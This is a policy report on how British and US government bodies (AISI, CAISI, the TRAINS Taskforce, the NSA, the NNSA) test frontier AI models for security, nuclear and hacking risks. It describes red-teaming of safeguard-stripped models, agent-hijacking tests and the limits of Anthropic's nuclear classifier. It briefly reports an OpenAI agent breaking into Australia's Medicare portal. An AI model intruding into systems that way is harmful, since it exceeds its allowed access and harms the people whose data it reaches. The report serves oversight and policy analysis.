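The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of technology companies, objected to AISI's partnership with Dstl as soon as the government announced it. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, saw it as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence, at a time when several large developers were offering their models for national security work.

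Khlaaf worried more about safety than secrecy. The most advanced models have security weaknesses, and an enemy may be able to extract sensitive information from their training data. A model that the army trained on secret documents could therefore leak them. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility of AISI investigating these risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would make the systems look ready for military use when they were not. Khlaaf argued that proper evaluation had to be independent and insulated from industry partnerships.

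The government does not appear to have answered AI Now directly. Its general defence was that the institute's work would stay the same and would protect the public from people who misuse AI. It described the task with Dstl as assessing risks, and did not say that AISI would approve systems for the armed forces. That description answers part of the objection, because studying how a model might help a terrorist make a weapon is very different from declaring it safe to use in war.

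AISI could face pressure from industry. When the government announced AISI's new name, it also announced a new agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. A different government unit was responsible for the agreement, but the same ministers wanted Anthropic's investment and its help with public services. AISI also needs Anthropic's goodwill to get any access to its models. If the Ministry of Defence then wants to buy a model quickly, AISI's staff could face pressure from the ministry as well as the company.

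There is little public evidence that such pressure has softened AISI's findings. In its November letter to the Prime Minister, AISI said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. An institute trying to please developers would probably not have written that. But the letter was about AI in general. The government would probably keep secret any assessment of a particular model that the armed forces wanted, so outsiders cannot check how AISI would describe one. Publishing the tests that a military system must pass, even without the results, would partly address Khlaaf's objection with little risk to security.

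### Australia and the limits of sharing with allies

AISI shares its work with other countries' institutes as well as with British agencies. On May 25, 2026, Britain and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding between AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says they will exchange information about what advanced models can do, share research findings and develop better testing methods. It also allows for staff exchanges. It does not mention classified information.

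Unclassified exchanges can still be useful. An OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and an executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the breach took months to detect and disclose. If Australian testers learned which traces the agent had left, they could tell AISI without revealing an intelligence source, and British hospitals could look for the same traces. Institutes can share their tools even more easily. Several, including the American one, already use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models, so they can compare results without exchanging secrets.

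Britain and Australia exchange secret intelligence reports through a separate channel, the Five Eyes alliance with the United States, Canada and New Zealand, whose agencies sometimes also publish joint warnings. In June 2026 the alliance warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. The NCSC and its counterparts also wrote joint guidance on the risks of AI agents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports.

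The allies normally apply the principle behind the American ORCON rule to one another's reports. If the NSA told GCHQ that a foreign state was preparing to use a certain model against hospitals, GCHQ might be able to show the report to a cleared AISI researcher, but the researcher could not discuss it with a colleague in the Australian institute without American consent. Australia's signals agency might already have the report, but it would also need American consent to tell the Australian institute. The two researchers could then spend a week discussing the model's ordinary test scores without being able to discuss why one score was urgent, even though both countries' agencies knew the reason.

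A staff exchange would not solve this by itself, because a visiting researcher would still need a clearance that the host country accepts and permission to see each sensitive report. The institutes could instead ask the agencies for a tearline, a less sensitive version of a report that both sides may read. It could be as simple as a request to test a model's skill with hospital software.

Allies can also withhold models. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Decades of cooperation between GCHQ and the NSA did not prevent this. AISI regained access after 17 days. Until then, it could not have used its own tests to warn the NCSC about a new model, however well the two worked together.

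Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which makes its reputation abroad more important. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither the United States nor China. Governments outside the Five Eyes may be less sure, because a GCHQ official recently ran the institute and Britain shares so much intelligence with Washington. AISI could reassure them by publishing its methods and letting their scientists repeat its tests, but repeating tests on the most capable models would require permission from the developers and perhaps the White House.

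## The US TRAINS Taskforce

In November 2024 the US government set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a standing group that brings together its model testers and security agencies. CAISI chairs the taskforce, whose members include the NSA, the Pentagon, nuclear laboratories and medical researchers. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, but the government has published almost nothing about the taskforce's part in them.

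### Origin and members

The taskforce grew out of President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum, which divided AI testing among several agencies. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, would try to test at least two leading models before their release, if the companies agreed. The NSA would build secret tests of whether a model could help hackers, and the Department of Energy would examine nuclear and radiological dangers. Every agency that tested a model was to send CAISI the results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

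NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* also lists chemical and biological weapons, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities among the subjects the group would cover. The members would develop tests, assess risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. NIST did not specify what each agency would contribute, but the agencies' usual work suggests most of it.

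| Founding member | What it can contribute |
|---|---|
| CAISI (chair) | Agreements that give access to models, and staff who design and run tests |
| NSA | Knowledge of how foreign states break into networks, and secret cyber tests |
| The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Knowledge of how the armed forces use AI |
| Department of Energy and ten national laboratories | Nuclear scientists, powerful computers and secure buildings |
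| DHS, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Knowledge of weak points in power, water and transport systems, and contacts with the people who run them |
| National Institutes of Health | Biologists who can judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work |

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories, chose as its representatives Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, the leader of its generative AI investment (PNNL, 2024). Neither appears to be a weapons specialist, so they would probably have to find a colleague with the right expertise when a model gave a worrying answer.

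The taskforce started two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about CAISI's future, because Trump planned to repeal the order under which Biden had created it. Both CAISI and the taskforce survived the repeal. In May 2026, NIST updated its notice to say that TRAINS had continued to expand and included participants from more than ten agencies.

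NIST did not name the additional members. Two months earlier, its slides for the Visiting Committee still listed only the founding members (NIST, 2026). Several agencies may have joined that spring, or NIST may have started counting bodies such as CISA separately from their parent departments.

### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA already had a unit for AI, the AI Security Center, when it joined the taskforce. Clark (2023) reports in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* that General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced the center in September 2023. The center combined the NSA's existing work on AI security, and its job was to help the armed forces, intelligence agencies and defence companies adopt AI safely.

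Nakasone defined AI security as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". A system might learn the wrong thing if an enemy tampered with its training data, do the wrong thing if someone hijacked it, and reveal the wrong thing if it leaked secrets. He also wanted to stop foreign spies from stealing American models. The center would draw on foreign intelligence and help companies understand who was trying to take their technology, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*.

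The NSA put the unit inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which exchanges threat information with private companies. By September 2024 more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies had joined. Kristina Walter, who ran the collaboration center, told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a smaller number of partnerships with the leading AI developers. The NSA would tell them which foreign states were attacking or misusing AI systems, so that the developers could stop it. Walter thought it fair to compare this with the NSA's closer cooperation with the CIA after September 11.

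Walter was adamant that the collaboration center's work with companies had no role in offensive cyber operations, but his assurance did not cover the parts of the NSA that break into foreign networks.

NIST lists the NSA as a member of the taskforce without mentioning the AI Security Center. But Biden had told the NSA in his memorandum to build its secret cyber tests through the center and in coordination with CAISI, so the center's staff were the obvious choice to take part. This meant that besides protecting models from attackers, they had to test what attackers could break into with a model's help. Both jobs suit people who think like hackers, but only the testing gives the NSA a say in assessing how dangerous a company's product is.

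The NSA has led the government's testing of the most capable models since June 2026, but its web page *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which uses the unit's new name, still describes almost only the first job.

### How a joint evaluation works

An evaluation begins with an agreement between CAISI and the developer. Companies normally forbid users from attacking a model's safeguards, so they waive their terms of service for CAISI. They also give CAISI access to models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.

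For example, testers may want to know whether a new model could help someone break into a power company. If the public version refuses to write the attack, they learn only that it refuses. The altered version shows them what a criminal could get by stealing the model or bypassing its safeguards. By also attacking the public version, they can find out how much protection the safeguards add.

Besides testing for dangerous abilities, CAISI runs automated tests of programming, reasoning and mathematics. To test whether a malicious instruction would hijack an AI agent, it built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. Another CAISI system searches for attacks by an evolutionary method, keeping the most successful attempts and varying them. The effort needed to find a successful attack indicates how well a model resists.

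Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. For example, if CAISI found that a model could break into a practice network, CISA could say whether real power companies use similar software, and the NSA could say whether foreign hackers already have a better method. Their feedback could show that an alarming laboratory result matters little in practice, or that a seemingly minor one matters a lot.

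If a test's questions or answers are classified, the model has to run in a classified facility. NIST has not explained how a model is transferred there, who decides to transfer it, or whether the government may keep a copy.

CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence, and the developer decides what to change. Biden's memorandum made CAISI the main channel for telling a company that its model could seriously harm public safety, so the company did not have to reconcile advice from half a dozen agencies. After a secret test, employees without clearances could receive only a tearline, such as advice to block a certain type of request. An engineer could add a filter in response but might not be able to tell whether it had solved the problem.

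The results also go to the security agencies. NIST's March 2026 slides list distributing findings to them "for use in their mission space" as one of three goals for TRAINS. The same finding might help CISA warn power companies and help the NSA spy. The slides don't include any limit on such uses, though the agreements with developers may.

### Open and secret tests

CAISI's mandate, published by NIST, is to "lead unclassified evaluations". Yet the agreements CAISI announced on May 5, 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified settings. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further than NIST, reporting that the models "will be tested in classified environments".

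The mandate and the agreements are compatible if CAISI leads the open tests and other agencies lead the secret ones, using models that CAISI has obtained. Biden's memorandum divided the work similarly. This division would also explain why CAISI's mandate lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples but omits nuclear weapons, which are the Energy Department's speciality. But the mandate directs CAISI to conduct evaluations in coordination with the intelligence agencies, and it does not bar cleared CAISI staff from secret tests.

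The boundary matters most when the results disagree. If CAISI's open tests suggest that a model is fairly harmless and a secret NSA test suggests the opposite, someone has to decide which result the government will act on and what to tell the company. Neither the mandate nor the announcement of the agreements specifies who makes these decisions.

Under the arrangement, a model that a developer lends to a civilian standards agency may also go to an intelligence agency. The agreements disclosed this, and industry groups' first reactions were favourable. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, called CAISI the "right institutional home" for the work. CAISI now had relationships with five of the most important American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had dealt with since the Biden administration.

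Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. On May 11, the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website, Rozen (2026) reports in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why.

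At the time, the Commerce Department was in a dispute with national security officials who wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models before release. One proposal would have created a large testing centre within ODNI. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would regard the tests as a weapon. The dispute is a plausible explanation for the removal, but nobody has confirmed it.

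Removing the page did not cancel the agreements, and their main terms remained in an e-mail bulletin that NIST had sent to subscribers. In early December 2026, the list of CAISI news on NIST's website still omitted the announcement but included the 2024 notice about the taskforce.

### The taskforce's record

CAISI conducted more than 40 evaluations, including tests of models that companies had not released by May 2026. NIST did not say how many involved other agencies or what it counted as an evaluation. The term could mean weeks of joint testing or a brief check of a model already on sale.

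The taskforce's members planned to develop new tests and conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. NIST's news list includes CAISI's assessments of Chinese models and its research on testing methods, but only the founding notice is devoted to the taskforce. There is no public example of an agency's classified information changing CAISI's assessment of a model, or of a developer fixing a flaw because of a joint test.

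Some of this silence is reasonable, since CAISI promises developers confidentiality and some of the tests are secret. Officials also told CAISI in 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations, but by then the taskforce had existed for about a year and a half. NIST could have published the number of joint evaluations, the agencies that took part and the number of times a developer changed a model as a result, without helping an attacker. Because it did not, outsiders cannot tell whether TRAINS members work as a team or do little more than exchange emails.

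CAISI is also poorly placed to lead much larger agencies. It receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials said CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring CAISI more money and influence, while critics fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. CAISI's strongest claim to the chair was its ability to get models from companies, which matters less now that the NSA has its own way to get them.

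The taskforce probably still exists, but the last direct evidence of its activity is NIST's update of May 2026. The following month, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that CAISI was expected to continue evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some taskforce members still cooperate. In October, CISA and the NSA led the publication of voluntary guidance on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The agencies could have written this guidance outside the taskforce, so it does not show that the taskforce is still active.

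The White House has created another AI task force, which leaves out CISA. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the new group could therefore struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. CISA has been a member of TRAINS from the start, so TRAINS could pass a warning about a model to the people who know the power and water companies, if its members still meet.

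## Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge

Of the dangers the TRAINS Taskforce covers, nuclear weapons are the hardest for an AI company to test for alone. American law makes information about nuclear weapon design secret even if nobody in government has seen it, so a company can't lawfully write the most important questions or keep the answers. In 2024 Anthropic began letting government nuclear experts question its models in secret. The experts later told the company which kinds of conversation were concerning, and Anthropic built a filter to detect them.

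### Secret from the moment it exists

Unlike the ordinary classification rules, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information secret without an official deciding to classify it, even if the government does not control it. The act defines "restricted data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, or the use of that material to generate energy, except data the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret". Under the Energy Department's reading of the act, a physicist who has never worked for the government creates restricted data by working out part of a weapon design at home.

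The courts have never settled whether Congress can make private ideas secret in this way. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had no clearance and had relied on unclassified sources. A federal judge blocked the article for about six months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. An AI company could argue in court that Congress lacks this power, but its employees could face up to ten years in prison if they passed on restricted data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States.

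A useful test needs questions whose answers would help someone build a weapon, and a marking scheme that shows which answers are right. Both would almost certainly be restricted data. A retired weapons scientist hired by an AI company could not tell its engineers whether an answer was correct, because confirming a lucky guess gives away the secret as surely as stating it. The company might even end up with restricted data on its servers, in a model's answer, and have nobody who could recognise it.

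Developers can still ask models questions based on open textbooks. OpenAI did this with o3-mini in early 2025, and acknowledged that working without classified information limited what it could assess. Biology is much easier to test, because most of the relevant science is public and a company can hire biologists to mark the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists automated tests and tests run by people for chemical and biological risks, but has no nuclear section.

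### From secret tests to a filter

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons. In April 2024, its experts began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a Top Secret environment. The experts then tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025.

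After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was in effect a tearline, a version of classified information written so that it can be shared more widely. Anthropic says the NNSA wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to use it.

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented ones. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, from which Anthropic generated more than 300 others, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results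 to the NNSA, which checked whether each label was correct. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

In results Anthropic published in August 2025, the filter caught 94.8 percent of harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2 percent of prompts correctly. All its errors were harmful prompts that it missed, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also notes.

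If the filter missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and mislabeled 3.8 percent of all prompts, then nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. That would mean the 300 prompts included about 220 harmful ones, of which the filter missed 11 or 12, and about 80 harmless ones. Eighty is a small sample to support a claim of no false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of the 80.

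Even a low rate of false alarms matters because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose users have 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 20 harmful ones. A filter with the published detection rate would catch about 19 of the 20. If it also flagged 1 percent of the harmless conversations, staff would have to find those 19 among 1,000 false alarms.

Synthetic prompts are also easier to classify than real ones. The NNSA's experts provided the warning signs, the examples and the final check, so the test mainly measured how well the filter had learned their list of warning signs. A malicious user might ask about something the experts had left out. Axios reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the filter, so the test results could be better than the filter's performance on unfamiliar questions.

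Anthropic then tried the filter on a share of real conversations with Claude. It wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East, where events had drawn attention to nuclear weapons. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The filter also flagged dangerous requests from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is stronger evidence than the test on invented prompts, but the testers were deliberately trying to look dangerous, and nobody can count the real conversations that the filter missed.

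Heidy Khlaaf, who also criticised AISI's defence ties, called Anthropic's promise "security theater", according to the AI Now Institute, and argued that the filter is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The filter could still matter if a model can combine public physics into something new, as the physicist working at home could, because the model could do so for anyone who asked. The NNSA's experts may know whether Claude could do this in 2024, but their results are secret, and Claude has become far more capable since then.

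### Other developers and the break of 2026

Anthropic offered its method to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, so that others could copy it. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* is meant to develop shared tests and safeguards, but the forum releases material only after expert review, because publications on the subject could help or attract attackers. There is no public sign that another developer has adopted the filter.

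The NNSA could test other companies' models if those companies agreed. OpenAI's reasoning models were already running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos National Laboratory, by August 2025 (NNSA, 2025). Scientists there use them for national security research. They could also test the models for weapons knowledge, although the NNSA's announcement was about research, not safety testing.

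In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months because of a dispute over its military use. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of the technology. In September, Anthropic lost its legal fight against the Pentagon's related designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). It is unclear whether the partnership with Anthropic to test models for nuclear weapons knowledge survived.

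Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four types of catastrophic risk, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons and none of which concerns nuclear weapons. The company may think the nuclear danger is smaller, or it may be unable to publish what it knows. Without the NNSA's help, Anthropic could keep running the filter, but its staff could not tell whether a stronger model had made the list of warning signs out of date.

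### Who can be cleared, and how long it takes

The Energy Department issues its own clearances for restricted data. An L clearance covers this data only at the Confidential level, while a Q clearance covers it up to Top Secret. A CAISI scientist with an ordinary Top Secret clearance would normally need one of these too. In Britain, people who pass a Security Check can work regularly with SECRET material and occasionally, under supervision, with TOP SECRET material. Regular access to TOP SECRET material requires Developed Vetting, which includes a long interview about the applicant's finances, relationships and habits.

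A new Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in the first half of 2025, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates applicants for most US departments. Developed Vetting typically took six months for recruits to the Huawei testing centre, according to the centre's oversight board in 2018. Both figures are old, and waiting times vary a lot from year to year, but waits that long are a serious problem in AI because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. An American tester who applied for a clearance on the day a company released a closed model might still be waiting when criminals could download an open model of similar strength.

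Many AI researchers cannot apply for an American clearance because clearances are normally only for citizens. In rare cases, officials can give a foreigner limited access to some secrets, but not to restricted data. Naturalised citizens are eligible, although investigators have to look into their relatives, property and friends abroad. Someone whose parents live in China can expect a longer wait and a greater chance of refusal.

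Britain is less strict about nationality for many posts, but it usually expects applicants to have lived in the country for five years before a Security Check and ten before Developed Vetting. A Canadian who moved to London in 2024 to join AISI might not qualify for Developed Vetting until 2034, unless officials made an exception.

Nationality rules can disrupt even work that requires no clearance. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government lifted the restrictions after several weeks of dispute, CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports. A rule that let only cleared staff test dangerous models would cause similar but permanent disruption.

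People who can get a clearance may not want one, because they have to show the government any paper that touches on their classified work before they publish it, and they may have nothing to show a future employer for a year of testing. An institute that clears only its most senior staff leaves classified results to be judged by the people with the least time to run tests.

### Secure rooms and computers

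A classified test needs a room that officials have inspected and approved, with alarms, special locks and soundproof walls, and staff leave their phones outside. The computers are often a bigger expense. A large model needs servers that can cost several hundred thousand dollars each, and a server that has handled restricted data can't simply be returned to ordinary use. An institute that tests a new model every few months would therefore pay for machines that sit idle much of the time.

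Sharing the machines reduces the cost. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, for the 2024 tests. In June 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud with the same company for restricted data up to the Secret level. If the cloud has enough suitable chips, several laboratories could test models on it without each buying their own machines. Top Secret tests would still need to run elsewhere.

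### When nobody may explain the safeguard

Suppose the NNSA's experts find that a model gives real help to someone who asks a series of harmless-looking engineering questions. They tell the only engineer at the company who has a Q clearance, and the engineer asks colleagues to make the filter flag such questions. When the colleagues object that this will annoy thousands of students and ask what the danger is, the engineer isn't allowed to tell them.

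The engineer cannot hint at the secret either. A filter rule that targeted only the dangerous questions would reveal what the secret concerns to anyone who can read the code. The engineer may have to ask for a much broader rule, which will cause more false alarms and be harder to defend. The engineer also cannot record the real reason for the rule in the code or in meeting minutes. A year later, when the engineer has left and users are complaining, someone may delete the rule because nobody knows what it was for.

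If the company's managers accept every request from a cleared employee, they can't catch the employee's mistakes, but if they treat these requests like any others, they will favor requests that come with reasons. Giving a security clearance to a senior manager who can order changes would help. The company could also label each rule as a government request and list a review date and a cleared person to ask. If the NNSA supplied harmless test prompts that the rule must catch, uncleared engineers could at least tell when they had stopped it from working.

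Anthropic avoided much of this difficulty because the NNSA wrote its list for the people building the filter. A government will have more trouble if it waits until it has a secret finding to consider who must act on it.

### Whether anyone outside can check

The public has to trust that the NNSA's list covers the right dangers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. Testing AI models for nuclear knowledge in secret requires a lot of that faith. Anthropic benefits from looking responsible and the NNSA from looking useful, and an outsider who suspected that the tests were poor could not prove it.

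A secret test can still produce warning signs that a company can use, as the NNSA's did, but the secrecy prevents others from checking the test. Anthropic could find out whether its filter matched the NNSA's list of warning signs, but not whether the list was complete. Publishing the list would let other scientists look for gaps, but it would also tell criminals how to avoid the filter.

NIST had to trust the NSA in much the same way over Dual EC, a cryptographic algorithm it standardized. But the NSA stood to gain from a weak standard, whereas the NNSA has no obvious reason to want a filter that misses requests from bomb-makers. NNSA experts are more likely to have missed something or exaggerated the danger than to have weakened the filter deliberately.

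Other cleared experts could catch both kinds of mistake. Scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, already review each other's work, so one laboratory could repeat the other's tests of a model. The United States and Britain share weapon design information under a 1958 agreement, so scientists at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment might be able to run their own tests. Congress could ask its auditors, some of whom hold clearances, to compare the results.

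Nuclear engineers, doctors and historians without clearances could check the filter's false alarms by sending it thousands of ordinary questions, far more than the 80 or so harmless prompts in the 2025 test, and publishing how many it flagged. The NNSA could also name the models it has tested and give the dates, which would show whether anyone has examined a model released since 2024. Outsiders cannot always check open testing either. Simula found that they could not reproduce several of the benchmark results in Anthropic's published documents.

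## The NSA's leading role in US model testing since June 2026

The NNSA tests models for nuclear knowledge because hardly anyone else may lawfully judge whether a model's answers are correct, but both CAISI and the NSA can test models for hacking. In spring 2026 officials fought over which of the two should lead that testing, and the NSA largely won. Under an order that President Trump signed on June 2, the NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to need early government testing. By December the agency was reportedly slowing the release of some models under a testing framework that the White House had chosen to keep secret.

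### How Mythos started the dispute

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. A software maker can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, so whoever finds one first can use it against every computer that runs the program. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave early access to 150 leading cyber defenders. It hoped they could repair the flaws before criminals or foreign states found them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

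Until then, the Trump administration had put speed ahead of safety rules. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, called in technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the office was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of any model used by federal, state or local government. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced CAISI's new testing agreements with three developers.

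The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wanted a new evaluation centre inside ODNI. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that the administration was considering government vetting of new models on a Tuesday and backing away from it by that Thursday. On Friday, a lobbyist complained that "there is no clarity", and CAISI took down its announcement. Sources for *The Washington Post* described the conflict between Commerce and the president's national security aides as a knife fight.

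### Why each side wanted to lead

The intelligence agencies' best argument for leading model testing was their expertise. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so its staff can judge whether a flaw found by a model would let an attacker into a well-defended system or only crash a program. They also know about targets and methods that most civilian testers may not see. If the evaluation centre were inside ODNI, its staff could compare a model's test results with secret reports on who was trying to steal or misuse the model, without waiting for a less classified version of those reports.

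Support for giving the agencies access went beyond the White House. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to let the NSA have the most capable hacking tools. But he thought the Commerce Department should have a role too, and that the government should be "cultivating — not damaging" its relationship with Anthropic, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*.

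Commerce could point to CAISI's head start in testing and its agreements with leading developers. CAISI could also test for more dangers. Uren notes that AI companies worry about models helping people to make biological and chemical weapons, which is not the NSA's speciality. An intelligence centre could borrow biologists from other agencies, but CAISI already did so through TRAINS.

Commerce's other argument was about trust, because its officials feared losing the cooperation of companies and foreign governments. An American company would much rather tell a German bank that a standards agency had tested its model than that a spy agency had. The NSA may also want to exploit an unpatched software flaw, which CAISI has no reason to do. NIST had already seen in the Dual EC case how much damage that conflict of interest can do.

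Uren concluded that the intelligence agencies should take part in testing but not control all of it, which is close to Himes's view. This is sensible for testing itself, because two teams can examine the same model. But giving both teams access does not settle who should decide what to do when they disagree.

### What the order of June 2 provides

Trump rejected an earlier version in May, hours before the signing ceremony. That version would have asked companies for 90 days of access to their models. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, reportedly led the opposition. The final order reduced the period to 30 days, which Sacks called a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

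Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) assigns model testing jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, with a deadline of 60 days. They must consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. Commerce can therefore comment on the testing system but can't block a decision, and the section doesn't mention CAISI.

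The three lead agencies are far from equal. The Treasury's main job is economic policy, and CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since 2025, according to *Noteworthy* (2026), a set of comments on the order by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. One of the researchers, Daniel Remler, found it "a mystery" that CAISI was not at least a joint leader. He also warned that putting an intelligence agency in charge might send the wrong message to allies considering adopting American technology.

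Under section 3, the agencies must first build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, after consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Read strictly, that phrase refers to setting the threshold, but Defense One and others take it to cover the decision on each model as well. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

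The second task is to design a voluntary framework for developers. It lets a company ask whether a model still in development is covered. The company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The government must protect the company's secrets and guard against theft by its own staff.

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model to a group of banks and power companies on March 31 and to the public in May. In January it asks whether the model is covered, and the NSA runs the benchmark and determines that it is. The developer can then open the model to government testers on March 1, while it and the government agree on which banks and power companies should have it. The 30 days end when those companies get the model, weeks before the public does. Section 3 does not specify what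 should happen if the testers find something alarming on March 30.

The final clause of section 3 prevents the section from being used as a basis for any mandatory licence, permit or approval for a new model, so the NSA cannot cite it to forbid a release. The clause applies only to section 3, and officials keep their powers under other laws. Later in June, officials used an export-control order to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

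### A label that developers cannot refuse

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, objected to the order the day it appeared. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." The NSA would choose the covered models using a test that companies could neither see nor contest, and only the later step of giving access to them would be voluntary.

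The label carries no penalty under the order, but a company could still lose business because of it. A hospital's insurer might ask why the hospital was using a model that the NSA considered dangerous, and the company could not check the score or explain it. The order also provides no appeal. Vivek Chilukuri, another CNAS researcher, expects disputes over the label to cause friction.

However, the NSA cannot benchmark a model it cannot use, so if a company withholds an unreleased model, the agency will have little basis for labelling it until it goes on sale. An unwanted label is therefore most likely for a model already on sale, when it is too late for early testing. Koopman's objection to the secrecy is stronger than his objection to the compulsion.

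Some secrecy is normal in model testing. If the tasks became public, developers could train their models on them, which would make the scores meaningless. Some tasks might also reveal flaws that the NSA knows about. But James Sanders of CNAS points out that evaluators routinely publish their methods and results, including those for hacking tests. The classified process requires much more trust than published testing does.

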